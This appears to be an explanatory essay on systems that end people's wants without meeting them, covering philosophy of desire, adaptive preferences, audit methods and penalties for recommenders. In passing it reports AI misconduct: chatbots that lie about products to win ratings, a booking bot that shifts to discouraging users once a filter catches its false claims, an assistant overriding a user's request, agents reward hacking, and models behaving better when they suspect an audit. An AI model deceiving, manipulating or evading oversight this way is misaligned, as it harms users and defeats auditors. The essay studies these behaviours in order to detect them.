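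A friend can do much the same for someone about to make a bad purchase. Suppose a man plans to spend $90 on a cable because he thinks it will sharpen his television picture, and his friend tells him that a $10 cable will give an identical picture. He wanted the expensive cable only for the picture, so he loses nothing by giving it up.

Addiction usually involves more than a false belief. A smoker who asks for help quitting probably knows what cigarettes do to him. He wants a cigarette now, but he also wants to stop wanting them, so a doctor who treats him sides with one of his wants against another.

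Chronic pain is a harder case. A woman whose back has hurt for ten years wants the pain to stop, and that want is neither mistaken nor conflicted. Some therapists teach patients like her to accept pain, so that they stop putting off their lives while they wait for a cure. If no treatment would relieve her pain, this may be the best help available. But if an injection would relieve it, and her clinic offers only therapy because therapy is cheaper, the clinic is talking her out of something she needs. People often disagree about whether a treatment would work, as they do over the back injections in Medicare's pilot.

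In each case a request ends without being fulfilled, and the person may be better off. Deciding whether she is requires both facts about her need and a view about what good it does to satisfy a want.

### What is a satisfied want worth?

According to the *desire-satisfaction theory* of well-being, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Zinke explains in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* that a desire is satisfied if the thing desired is the case, whether or not the person knows it or feels satisfied. So the customer in Vending-Bench who wrongly believed her refund was coming had an unsatisfied desire, however content she felt.

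The theory gives less protection to someone whose desire really changes. Zinke points out that if Ann has a banana and wants an apple, we can give her an apple or make her prefer the banana. Either way, she then has what she wants.

In 1982 the political philosopher John Rawls turned this into an objection. He argued that if only satisfaction matters, people must be ready to take up any new aims, and even "to abandon attachments and loyalties", whenever that promises more satisfaction overall. Brian Barry replied in *Utilitarianism and Preference Change* (1989) that Rawls had assumed we should want as many satisfied desires as possible. Barry thought it more plausible that we should satisfy the wants people actually have. Someone who agrees can be "in favor of making desires satisfied, but neutral about making satisfied desires".

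The forum post *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* discusses an example that the philosopher Richard Arneson used to press an objection like Rawls's. Arneson imagines being married to Sam, close to family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would remove all these attachments and leave him wanting only things like casual sex, mindless work and television. Television is much easier to get than a good marriage, so he could satisfy more desires over his lifetime by taking the pill. Arneson objects that, under a desire theory, he should then take it.

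Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, defends a different view, *antifrustrationism*, which holds that a frustrated desire is bad, but a satisfied desire is no better than not having the desire. Fehige imagines painting the tree nearest to Sydney Opera House red and giving Kate a pill that makes her want it to be red. Her new desire is satisfied, but it is hard to see how this does her a favor.

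Another of Zinke's examples can be used to compare the three views. Ann is a teenager who longs to be a pop star but sings terribly. Suppose her dream has a strength of 5. The last column shows every outcome judged by the wants she has now, which is one way to interpret Barry's view.

| What happens | Satisfaction adds, frustration subtracts | Antifrustrationism | Only her present wants count |
|---|---|---|---|
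| She becomes a star | +5 | 0 | +5 |
| She keeps the dream and fails | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| A pill removes the dream | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| A pill replaces it with an equally strong want that she can satisfy | +5 | 0 | −5 |

If satisfying a desire adds to a person's well-being and frustrating one subtracts from it, the pill that replaces Ann's dream is as good for her as stardom, which Arneson finds absurd. Under antifrustrationism, which counts only frustrated desires, erasing the dream without replacing it is also as good as stardom. Similarly, a count of open requests falls by the same amount whether a request is fulfilled or deleted.

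If only her present wants count, neither pill helps Ann. This rule would protect her from anyone who found it convenient to change her mind, but it seems too strict when the dream is hopeless. *Hidden Desires* (Yu, 2022) gives the similar example of a man who badly wants to be taller but can't grow. He would be better off if he came to like his height.

### Outbidding an old desire

Yu thinks desire theorists can reject many such pills without changing their theory. The test case, from the philosopher Dale Dorsey, is a fictional Air Force pilot named Faith. She has long wanted to be an astronaut and has one set of tests left. She could instead swallow a pill that would make her want, just as strongly, to be an Air Force pilot, which she already is. Most people think she should take the tests, although either choice would satisfy an equally strong desire.

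Yu answers that Faith probably has other desires that the story leaves out. She may want to keep the ambitions that make her who she is, to avoid changing her mind by artificial means, or to live a meaningful life. Yu gives her ambition a strength of 5 and one of these other desires a strength of 3. A critic could respond by imagining a stronger pill that also makes Faith glad to have lost her ambition.

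| Faith's choice | Total |
|---|---|
| She becomes an astronaut | 5 + 3 = 8 |
| She takes the pill | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| She takes a pill that also makes her glad of the change, with strength 3 | 5 − 3 + 3 = 5 |
| The same, with strength 6 | 5 − 3 + 6 = 8 |

Yu accepts that the last pill would leave Faith as well off as becoming an astronaut, but suggests that self-respect might still give her a reason to refuse it. With a gladness of strength 9, though, the total would be 11, and the pill would leave her better off than becoming an astronaut. Anyone who can set the strength of a new desire can therefore always make it outweigh the old ones.

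Antifrustrationism avoids this problem. Becoming an astronaut scores 0 and every version of the pill scores −3, because the new desires add nothing, however strong they are. But it implies a very bleak view of life. A person who got everything she wanted would be no better off than if she had never been born, and a single unmet want would make her worse off. Fehige accepts this, but few people would.

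Counting only present wants has its own problems. A 25-year-old who cares nothing about retirement still benefits from a pension, because she will want the money at 70. And if an advertisement has already made a boy want a skateboard, getting one is still good for him.

A more careful version would ignore only wants that exist because of the act we are judging. The young woman will want money at 70 whatever we do now, so that want counts. But Arneson will want a life of television only if he takes the pill. The forum post argues that if he refuses it, nobody has neglected the wants it would have created, because they never exist. In effect, this rule judges an act by the person's baseline wants. But it gives no credit for introducing people to things they come to love. Yu mentions someone who would love Burmese food but has never tried it.

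Zinke suggests a simpler rule of thumb: satisfy people's existing preferences, and change them only if satisfying them is impossible. Under this rule, Ann's parents may steer her toward painting, sports or punk music. If she later wants a honeymoon in the mountains, her husband wants one by the sea, and they can afford only one trip, a friend may try to change either one's mind. But nobody may plug people into what Zinke calls a *preference adjustment machine*, which deletes every unsatisfied desire and makes people long for whatever is already the case.

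Zinke admits that a theory that values only satisfied preferences gives no reason to satisfy existing ones first, so the reason has to come from something else, such as autonomy. The rule also depends heavily on who decides what is impossible. A shop that would rather keep $60 may tell a customer that refunds are impossible when they are only expensive.

### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster used the fable as a model for *adaptive preferences*, which people form because their options are limited. Elster worried that if the fox doesn't want the grapes, a tally of satisfied wants records no loss when he goes without them.

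Elster didn't object to every adjustment of this kind. He contrasted the fox, whose preference changes without his noticing, with people who deliberately shape their own desires. *Autonomy, Value, and Conditioned Desire* describes one such person, Hansel, who gets distracted at work and wishes he were motivated, so he puts himself through conditioning until he wants to work. Most people would probably regard the new desire as his own, because he chose to acquire it.

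It also helps to see whether the want comes back when the option does. If someone lowers the vine and the fox immediately wants the grapes, he was probably indifferent before because he couldn't reach them. If he had tasted them and found them sour, he would still leave them alone.

In the fable, nobody put the grapes out of the fox's reach, but the sociologist Steven Lukes was more concerned with cases in which somebody gains when other people don't want something. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), he argued that political scientists had paid too much attention to open disputes, in which one side visibly wins. Some had also studied how the powerful keep an issue off the agenda, much as a phone menu with no option for refunds does. Lukes added a third dimension of power, shaping what people believe and want so that they never form a grievance.

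This kind of power is hard to prove, because people with no complaint and people whose complaints never formed are equally quiet. Lukes looked for evidence in comparisons, including Matthew Crenson's study of two neighboring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago acted against air pollution in 1949. Gary, which US Steel dominated, did not until 1962. People in Gary had just as much reason to dislike dirty air, so East Chicago gives some idea of what they might have demanded without the company's influence. But the delay alone doesn't show that the company changed what they wanted. They may have wanted clean air all along and thought it pointless or risky to say so, which would be suppression.

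### Who decides that a want is distorted?

The idea of an adaptive preference is easy to abuse. A man who lost his hearing at 30 may say at 50 that he no longer wants it back. An outsider could call this sour grapes, but the man, probably unlike the outsider, has lived both with and without hearing. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has objected to dismissing disabled people's accounts of their own lives in this way.

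There is also no agreed standard for what makes a want suspect. Fehige and Wessels (1998), in *Preferences*, say that some preferences have "a fishy history", citing the standard examples of a drug, brainwashing, a disease and an unfair biography. They add that the standards for judging this are debatable and, some would say, suspect themselves. An unfair biography could cast doubt on nearly anything a poor person wants. Heathwood (2005), in *The problem of defective desires*, defends counting people's actual desires, including artificially aroused ones. He argues that such desires either aren't defective or are defective in a way that a desire theory can accommodate.

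One reply to the charge of paternalism is that doubting how a want arose doesn't entitle anyone to overrule it. The deaf man's doctor can tell him about a new implant and leave the decision to him. If he understands what it would do and still turns it down, the doctor has no good reason to keep calling his contentment sour grapes.

The charge also applies to whoever first changed the want. Alice's assistant had already overridden her judgment by making her content with her old habits, so respect for her judgment would be a strange reason to forbid her friends to question that contentment. They can remind her that she once asked for help with her diet, and let her choose again.

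These replies work best when the person can easily get the option back and try it. They help less with someone who has spent 40 years without an education she might have loved. By then she can't find out what she would have wanted, and nobody else can be sure either.

### Four tests, and where each one fails

The arguments so far suggest four tests of whether someone has ended another person's want legitimately. Each is useful, but none works in every case.

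**Accurate information.** This test separates the doctor, who told her patient the truth about antibiotics, from the agent who blamed the tap water. But a company can pass it by making the truth discouraging. Suppose a shop requires nine phone calls before it pays a refund, and tells the kettle customer so. She reasonably decides that $60 isn't worth nine calls and withdraws her claim. The shop told her nothing false, but it created the obstacle that changed her mind.

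**Consent beforehand** is one test. Hansel and the smoker who asks for treatment pass easily. Alice's assistant fails because she had asked it to do the opposite. But the test is too strict for a man who believes that his doctors are poisoning him. He refuses the medicine that would end the delusion, so requiring his prior consent would leave him ill and terrified.

Ending a want is less risky when the change can be reversed. A patient who tries pain therapy can stop going, so a mistake would do her less harm than if the change were permanent. But some good changes are permanent. Someone who understands why antibiotics don't cure colds can't easily go back to believing that they do, and she is no worse off for that. A reversible change can also be harmful if it removes the wish to reverse it, as with Alice, who could turn off her assistant any evening but is happy with it.

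A test of whether ending a want helps someone should require her approval both before and after, because a pill can make her approve of having taken it, and people may agree beforehand to something they later bitterly regret. Requiring both rules out the pills that Arneson and Faith would refuse. Carroll and colleagues have a formal counterpart in which every version of the person must approve. The philosopher Voorhoeve argues that having the preferences one wants to have is central to human life, but that this is very hard to measure when the standard by which a person judges her preferences also changes.

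A harmful change can pass this test if it happens in small steps. Suppose an app leads a runner from a sensible diet to a dangerous one in ten stages. She agrees to each stage beforehand and is glad of it afterward, because the previous stage has already altered her idea of a normal meal. At the start, the tenth stage would have horrified her. The app would fail if the test also required that she would have approved of that stage at the start. But this requirement would also rule out some good changes, such as a career that a person loves at 40 but would have rejected at 15.

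A change can pass all four tests and still leave a need unmet. Suppose a landlord refuses to repair the heating in January and instead offers his tenant a pill that makes people enjoy the cold. He describes its effects truthfully, and a second pill would reverse them. She accepts because she has given up on the repair, and she is pleased with the result. But her flat is still cold enough to make her ill, and the landlord has avoided paying for a boiler.

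Zinke's rule applies to this case because the landlord could have repaired the heating. If the tenant were spending the winter at an Antarctic research station with a warm place to sleep, where nobody can change the weather, the same pill would be much more like the therapy for chronic pain.

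## How to detect it

To find out whether a system serves people, an auditor should measure their need using something the system doesn't control and isn't scored on. Intercom's count of resolutions fails both tests, because its AI agent, Fin, ends the conversations and Intercom's fee depends on how they end. A thermometer reading from a tenant's flat is much better evidence. The landlord can discourage complaints about the cold, but the reading stays low until he heats the flat.

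Official figures can also mislead. In June 2025 the "average speed of answer" on the US Social Security Administration's phone line was 13.3 minutes. According to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025), the agency's inspector general found that callers who stayed on hold instead of requesting a callback waited 64.5 minutes. Test callers reported an average wait of an hour and 45 minutes, and the line dropped many of their calls. The published figure may be correct by definition, but the agency had also been calling it the "wait time".

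### Following up with people who went quiet

The most direct method is to find people who stopped asking and learn what happened to them. HIV researchers have done this with patients who stopped coming to clinics, because clinics often don't hear when a patient has died.

Holmes, Sikazwe and colleagues (2018), in *Estimated mortality on HIV treatment*, studied 165,464 adults in four provinces of Zambia. According to clinic records, 1.9% of patients died within two years. But the clinics had lost touch with 17% of their patients, who were more than 90 days late for an appointment. The researchers chose about a tenth of these at random, and health workers tried at least three times to find each one, first by phone and then in person. They learned what had happened to three-quarters of these patients. After correcting for the deaths they found, the researchers estimated that 7.0% of all patients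 died within two years.

The correction has to cover the people nobody looked for. In a similar study in Kenya, *Sampling-Based Approaches to Improve Estimation of Mortality among Patient Dropouts*, 1.7% of patients died within a year, according to the records. Adding the deaths that outreach workers discovered raised this to 2.8%. But the workers had found out what happened to only 621 of the 3,624 patients who had dropped out. Using those 621 to estimate deaths among the rest raised the figure to 9.2%.

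People who drop out of contact haven't always come to harm. *Correcting mortality estimates among children and youth on antiretroviral therapy* reports that patients lost to follow-up but found through linked health records had lower mortality than patients who stayed in care. Many may have moved to another clinic. In a different group of countries, lost patients whom researchers traced had slightly higher mortality than those who stayed, so the result may also depend on how researchers look for people.

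A business could use this method on Fin's silent customers. In the earlier example, 400 of 1,000 customers left without replying, so the true resolution rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Suppose the business phones 100 of the 400 at random, reaches 75 and finds that 19 still have their problem. Between 19 and 44 of the 100 then still have it, depending on how many of the 25 it couldn't reach do. The resolution rate is therefore between about 52% and 62%, ignoring sampling error. Phoning another 100 people wouldn't narrow this range if a quarter of them didn't answer, so the business should first try harder to reach the 25.

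Follow-up calls might take an employee a couple of days. Call Centre Helper's *The Difference Between Measuring Repeat Contacts and First Contact Resolution* recommends waiting a while before asking customers, so that they have time to find out whether the advice worked. The calls still miss people who never started a request and, unless the caller checks, people who wrongly believe their problem is solved.

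### Counting returns on every channel

A cheaper method is to count the customers who contact a company again about the same problem within a fixed period, such as 14 days. Phone systems can produce much of this count automatically.

The count has to include every channel. According to Gartner's *How to Measure and Interpret First Contact Resolution (FCR)* (2024), most service organizations believe they measure whether the first contact solved the problem, but they usually look at only one channel. Fin's deduction for returning customers is even narrower because it applies only within the same conversation. A customer who gives up on the chat, then calls, then sends an email may count as a success in the chat and again on the phone. Connecting the three contacts requires a shared customer or order number, which can be expensive to add to old systems.

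Unmet needs can generate a lot of work. The National Audit Office's *HMRC customer service* (2024) reports an estimate by HMRC, Britain's tax authority, that 72% of its calls in 2023–24 were "failure demand". This includes calls caused by HMRC's mistakes and delays or by customers' errors, and calls from customers chasing progress. Not all of these are repeat contacts, but customers chasing progress are usually asking about a need that HMRC hasn't yet met.

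Repeat contacts are a good way to detect redirecting, because a customer sent to the wrong department often returns. They don't detect suppressing well, since they would fall to zero if a company made itself impossible to reach. Counting them over three days is too short to catch a router that fails again after a week, while counting over 90 days will include many unrelated problems.

### Comparing people the system didn't touch

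Follow-up can show that a customer still has her problem, but she might have had it without the system too. To estimate how often that would happen, an auditor needs to look at similar people the system didn't affect, as researchers did when they compared Medicare's six pilot states with the rest of the country.

A company can detect this failure more reliably by assigning customers at random. It could send 5% of them straight to an employee, then ask both groups two weeks later whether they got what they needed. Comparing the number of open requests wouldn't be enough.

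Detecting a small difference requires large groups. Suppose 10% of customers who go to an employee still have their problem, compared with 12% of those who go to the bot. The company would need answers from about 3,800 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If only 5% of customers go straight to an employee, the company would need about 76,000 customers to fill that group, even if everyone answered the survey.

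For a feed, the comparison group should be new users. In the X experiment, switching the algorithm off didn't undo its apparent effects, so what people want after using it is a poor guide to what they would have wanted without it.

### Why appeals mislead

Appeals are an unreliable audit of a system's decisions because people choose which ones to appeal, and they appeal very few. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) found that patients and doctors appealed only 11.5% of refusals by Medicare Advantage's private insurers. Insurers at least partly overturned 80.7% of the appealed refusals.

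| Of every 1,000 refusals | Number |
|---|---|
| Nobody appealed | 885 |
| Insurer overturned its refusal | 93 |
| Insurer upheld its refusal | 22 |

If the 80.7% is read as an error rate, four in five refusals were wrong, whereas counting only successful appeals would put the figure below one in ten. The table doesn't show which is closer to the truth, because it doesn't record whether the other 885 were correct.

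A random audit of refused requests can detect this failure. The HHS Office of Inspector General used one in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). Auditors drew 250 refusals of prior authorization at random from a week's decisions by 15 of the largest insurers and excluded ineligible cases. Coding experts checked the requests against Medicare's rules. When a case depended on medical necessity, a physician read the records, and a panel of three physicians had to agree before the auditors counted the treatment as necessary.

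The audit estimated that 13% of refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules, or 1,631 requests in that one week of June 2019. In 2014–2016, insurers overturned about 75% of appealed refusals, including refusals to pay for care already given. In 2018, appeals reversed about 6% of all prior authorization refusals. The periods differ, but the audit's 13% is far below the overturn rate and about twice the share of all refusals that appeals reversed.

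The audit's reviewers saw only the records insurers supplied, and experts can disagree about medical necessity. The audit also required far more skilled labor than counting appeals, but it included patients who had given up.

A successful appeal doesn't prove that the original refusal was careless, because, as KFF notes, the first request may have lacked a required document. A low overturn rate isn't necessarily good either. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) notes that insurers don't have to publish how many appeals they received, so a rate of 0% may mean that none succeeded or that nobody appealed. An insurer could also lower its rate by rejecting valid appeals.

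### Requests with a known right answer

An auditor can also submit requests that the system ought to grant. If 100 testers send a shop valid claims for faulty kettles and 60 get refunds, the shop has failed the other 40, whatever its records show. The testers know what they are owed and pursue their claims until they get an answer or the shop makes it impossible to continue.

That persistence is also a weakness, because real customers differ. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave AI assistants the same tasks with different simulated users. On 132 customer-service tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 94.7% of the time with users who doubted themselves, but 72.0% with users who asked for reasons. An auditor who used only one kind of customer would have missed this difference. Asking for reasons sometimes led assistants to transfer a case unnecessarily.

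Completing the task didn't always meet the user's needs. On customer-service tasks, the 20 assistants did best with the self-doubting users, averaging about 79 out of 100, but scored only 37 for meeting the needs those users expressed. These users wanted the assistant to check a fact against their account or order, and an assistant could finish the task without doing so. In coding, 44% of the scored conversations that produced a working program left at least one expressed need partly or wholly unmet.

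Tests like these are easy to repeat, but Deng and colleagues caution that simulated users may not behave like people. Each test also lasts only one conversation, so it can't reveal a change that takes months. Staged tests are becoming less reliable because AI models increasingly recognize possible tests and may behave better with an auditor than with a customer.

### Rating after the consequences

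Ratings are more useful when raters know how things turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, introduces a way to train chatbots on such ratings. Its experiments also show how badly ratings given before the outcome is known can mislead an auditor.

They define a user's *utility* as the total benefit of what happens after the conversation:

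U = Σ γᵗ *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

Here *r* is the benefit to the user at step *t*, judged by her own preferences, given the state of the world *s* and her action *a*. The discount γ is a number below 1 that makes later benefits count for less. The *foresight value* is the utility expected under the user's beliefs after she talks to the chatbot. The *hindsight value* is the utility expected under a separate model of the world, in which the chatbot's claims aren't assumed to be true. A chatbot that lies about a television can raise the foresight value without making the television any better.

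In the main experiment, a simulated shopper needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. She can buy one of three products or nothing, and only the chatbot has the full list of features. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the feature scores −1. Buying a product with the feature scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid. If two of the televisions have 8K and cost $1,500 and $1,800, buying the more expensive one scores 0.83.

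Liang and colleagues trained a chatbot, a small Llama model, on ratings that simulated shoppers gave before learning whether they had bought the right thing. The chatbot's average rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the shoppers' average utility fell to −0.71. Only an unsuitable purchase has negative utility, so at least 71% of shoppers made one. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When shoppers instead learned the outcome before rating, the resulting chatbot's average rating was 0.41 and the shoppers' average utility was 0.18.

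The researchers then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, who rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned products | 64% | 23% |

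An auditor with only the first row would have slightly preferred the worse chatbot.

People who didn't buy anything had no new information when they gave their second rating. If the chatbot had talked someone out of a suitable television, they wouldn't have found out that it suited them, so this version of the test could miss what the booking chatbot did to the film festival user. An auditor could fix that by also telling people about the options they turned down.

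Consequences also take time to appear. Liang and colleagues prove that if you look only *N* steps ahead, your estimate of the difference in utility between two chatbots is off by at most γ^(*N*+1) × *R* / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and *R* is the gap between the largest and smallest possible benefit at each step. Suppose each step is a week, benefits range from 0 to 1, and γ is 0.9. After 10 weeks the error could still be 3.1, out of a possible total of 10. After 50 weeks it is below 0.05.

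During training, an AI model can simulate the outcomes, which avoids waiting for real ones. This worked even when the simulator was the chatbot's own small model, though utility reached only 0.12. An auditor of a deployed chatbot can wait for the real outcomes.

### Two users in a hundred

All of these methods can fail if the auditor looks only at averages. Suppose a chatbot mistreats 2% of its users, as the therapy chatbot learned to do, and an auditor reads 100 random conversations. The chance that at least one of them involves a mistreated user is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

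But if the auditor scores each of 100 conversations from 0 to 100 and averages the results, two mistreated users can lower the average by at most two points. Chance can easily hide a drop that small, because if individual scores typically differ from the mean by 15 points, the average will typically be off by about 1.5 points.

Reading the conversations works better than averaging their scores, provided the auditor recognizes the bad cases. If 2% of conversations are bad and she reads 100 at random, she has an 87% chance of catching at least one, but only 63% if she notices half of the bad cases she reads. She also can't tell from a single case whether the chatbot made an isolated mistake or treats a whole group badly. To get 100 conversations from that 2%, she would need to sample about 5,000 at random.

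Audits therefore have to examine subgroups and the worst cases separately. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) reports that, in June 2024, 19 organizations refused 12% of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term care after a hospital stay. They refused 40% of requests from people who already lived in nursing homes and 11% of all others. These figures imply that nursing home residents made only a few percent of the requests, so their high refusal rate barely raised the overall rate. The gap is a reason for auditors to review those refusals, though it doesn't prove that they were wrong.

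Auditors have to think of a subgroup before they can check it, and nobody would have thought to compare users who liked red with users who liked blue. Checking many groups also produces false alarms. With 20 independent comparisons and the usual 5% threshold, there is a 64% chance that at least one looks significant by luck, so auditors should retest any worrying result on new data.

A company needs a signal other than low ratings to find the worst cases, because the therapy chatbot's victims rated it highly. Software can screen every conversation cheaply, but it may rely on the wrong evidence. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) describes a small model trained to spot AI agents that cheated on computer tasks. Given one log with cheating and one without, it picked out the one with cheating about 95% of the time. It depended heavily on the reasoning that the agents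 had written in the logs. When that reasoning was removed, leaving mostly the agents' actions, the model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A version trained without the reasoning reached 76%.

### When the want itself has changed

Most of these methods depend on someone noticing that something is wrong, and Alice wouldn't, because her assistant left her content with her old diet.

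| Method | Suppressing | Redirecting | Dissolving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following up with silent people | Yes | Yes | Only if it measures the need itself |
| Counting repeat contacts | Rarely | Often | No |
| Untouched comparison group | Yes, if it measures needs | Yes, if it measures needs | Yes, if it measures needs or wants |
| Appeals | Only if people persist | Sometimes | No |
| Test requests | Yes | Yes | Attempts in a conversation, but not slow changes |
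| Hindsight ratings | If people can still be reached | If the substitute's failure becomes clear | Not if the person judges by her new wants |

An auditor can sometimes measure the need without asking for anyone's opinion. The Zambian researchers counted deaths, so they didn't need to know whether patients were satisfied with their clinics. Alice's doctor could check her blood pressure. But no instrument can measure whether someone still needs to become a poet or see a film festival.

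A record of what people originally wanted helps in those cases. When people start using a service, the company can ask what they hope to get from it, store their answers where the system can't change them, and ask again months later. Alice's original request would show that she once wanted something she no longer asks for, which her satisfaction rating would not reveal.

A record of what people first wanted is most useful alongside a comparison group. Suppose 1,000 people tell a chatbot when they sign up that they want to stop gambling, and six months later 300 no longer want to. In a randomly chosen group of 1,000 who didn't use the chatbot, 180 have changed their minds. The chatbot has probably caused about 120 more people to abandon the goal, even if all 300 are satisfied. An auditor can then read the conversations of those 300 people, show them what they first wrote and ask what changed.

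The record can't show whether the change was good, since the man whose friend saved him from buying a $90 cable also abandoned an earlier goal. It also doesn't show what people wanted before another company's feed influenced them. And a file of people's early hopes and worries is sensitive, because a list of people who once wanted to stop gambling would be valuable to a casino.

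## How to penalize it

At the help desk described earlier, serving a request costs 6 and eliminating it costs 1, so the desk saves 5 each time it eliminates a request instead of serving it. A fine cancels that saving only if it also makes up for the cases auditors miss. If auditors catch a share *q* of the eliminated requests and charge a fine *F* for each one, the desk pays an average of *q* × *F* per elimination. This average must be at least 5 to cancel the saving, so *F* must be at least 5/*q*. If auditors catch one case in ten, the fine has to be at least 50, more than eight times the cost of serving the request.

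Under many contracts, the only penalty for a case that turns out badly is losing the fee for that case. Suppose a contractor runs the desk and earns 8 for every request it closes, and auditors catch one elimination in ten.

| What the contractor does | Average profit per request |
|---|---|
| Serves the person | 2 |
| Eliminates the request, with no penalty | 7 |
| Eliminates it, and loses the fee if caught | 6.2 |
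| Eliminates it, and loses the fee plus 42 if caught | 2 |

Losing the fee amounts to a fine of 8, which would be enough only if auditors caught at least 62.5% of cases. Intercom's deduction for returning customers has the same weakness, as does the rule that WISeR firms give back their fee after a successful appeal. Both rules take away the profit only from cases that are discovered.

Large fines hurt honest contractors if auditors make mistakes. Suppose auditors also wrongly flag 2% of the requests the desk served. The fine must then be at least 5/(0.10 − 0.02), or 62.5, and an honest desk loses, on average, 1.25 of its profit of 2. If auditors wrongly flag 4%, the necessary fine rises to about 83 and an honest desk loses money. Improving the audits may therefore help more than raising the fine.

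Charging the same fine for every method can also push a desk toward the methods auditors are least likely to detect. Suppose auditors detect half of the cases in which a customer gave up in a phone menu, but only one in fifty of those in which an agent talked a customer out of a valid claim. With a fine of 50, the first method costs the desk an average of 25 per customer and the second costs 1. A desk that cared only about money would stop obstructing people and start misleading them, much as the booking chatbot began discouraging users once a filter caught its false claims.

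### Penalizing a recommender for changing its users

A developer can't fine a recommender, but it can lower the recommender's score during training. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, worked out a way to do this before a system reaches the public:

1. The company collects records of what its existing recommenders showed people and what those people chose.
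2. It trains a model to estimate each user's preferences from her history. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the developers assume a rule for how preferences lead to choices, and the model learns preferences that would explain the choices in the records.
3. It simulates a new recommender. The model estimates what a user wants now, predicts her next choice, adds that choice to her history and repeats the process.
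4. It runs the same simulation with a recommender that picks posts at random. This gives the baseline, an estimate of how her preferences would have changed if no recommender had been pursuing a goal.

The company then trains the new recommender to maximize the average of

*r*(*u*ₜ) + *ν*₁ *r*(*u*₀) + *ν*₂ *r*(*u*ₜ′)

Here *r* is the value of the post she chose, judged by her preferences at that moment (*u*ₜ), her preferences at the start (*u*₀) and her baseline preferences (*u*ₜ′). The weights *ν*₁ and *ν*₂ set the strength of the penalty. If the recommender makes her love posts she would have hated at the start, the first term rises but the other two fall.

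The choice of weights can change what the system does, as in the case of Bob, who becomes a conspiracy theorist after one video. Ten conspiracy videos score +800 by his preferences at each step, −1,000 by his initial preferences, and −1,000 by the preferences he would have had if the system had done nothing. If the last two scores each have a weight of 1, the videos total −1,200 and doing nothing totals 300, so the system doesn't show them. If each has a weight of 0.3, the videos total 200 and doing nothing totals 160, so it does.

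Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users who all started with similar tastes. In the simulation, users with certain other tastes chose more predictably, so a recommender could gain engagement by moving users toward those tastes. The table shows the results for recommenders trained directly on these users.

| Recommender | Engagement | Judged by initial preferences | Judged by baseline preferences |
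|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Trained on long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender got the most engagement from posts that its users would originally have found worthless. The penalty largely fixed this, but engagement fell by 30%. The researchers call this loss slight, but a company that sells advertising would probably consider it substantial.

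A real company would have to train and test its recommender on the estimated users from step 3. The penalty worked about as well when the researchers trained that way. But the estimates made the unpenalized recommender look better than it was. Judged by users' baseline preferences, its posts had an estimated score of 2.05, when the true score was −1.09. The estimates still ranked the penalized recommender above the unpenalized one, which is enough to choose between them but not to certify that either is harmless.

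The baseline is also only a rough approximation of life without a recommender, since a month of random videos would be strange too. The penalty applies to any departure from the baseline, including good ones. The researchers accept this for the sake of caution.

### Removing the motive

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to ensure that a system gains nothing from changing people, instead of penalizing the change. They call part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, *delicate* if its ideal state is hard to specify and deliberately manipulating it can easily do harm.

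The method changes how training calculates the reward for an action. It holds the delicate part at the value it would have had under some default action, and counts only the effects that reach the reward by other routes. A recommender would then get credit for finding a post that suits a user's existing tastes, but not for any extra clicks it gets by changing those tastes.

They illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push him into a river. An ordinary agent pushes him and collects the 10 points. Under the path-specific objective, training calculates the reward as if he were still on the path, so pushing him gains nothing and the agent goes the long way.

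If the person falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short path past him. It has no incentive to push him in or pull him out.

The researchers also tried the method in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, treating users' interests, but not their loyalty to the site, as delicate. Interests drifted more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but they still drifted because even random recommendations change them somewhat in this simulation.

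A path-specific objective protects people only when the side effects of ordinary behavior are mostly harmless, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call *stability* and admit is hard to prove. If X's feed shifts readers' opinions only as a side effect of optimizing for immediate clicks, a path-specific objective would leave the feed unchanged. A penalty on preference shifts could change the feed, because the penalty depends on the size of the shift, even when the shift is a side effect.

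### A budget for influence

*Constructive Alignment* proposes to limit influence without forbidding it. At each step, designers would measure the gap between a person's expected preferences with the system and her expected preferences under a baseline. No gap may exceed a fixed cap, and the sum of the gaps may not exceed a budget *B*.

The sum is meant to catch slow changes, such as when the runner's app leads her to a dangerous diet in ten small stages. If each stage moves her one unit further from the baseline, the gaps are 1, 2, 3 and so on. They add up to 21 by the sixth stage, so a budget of 20 would stop the app before it got there.

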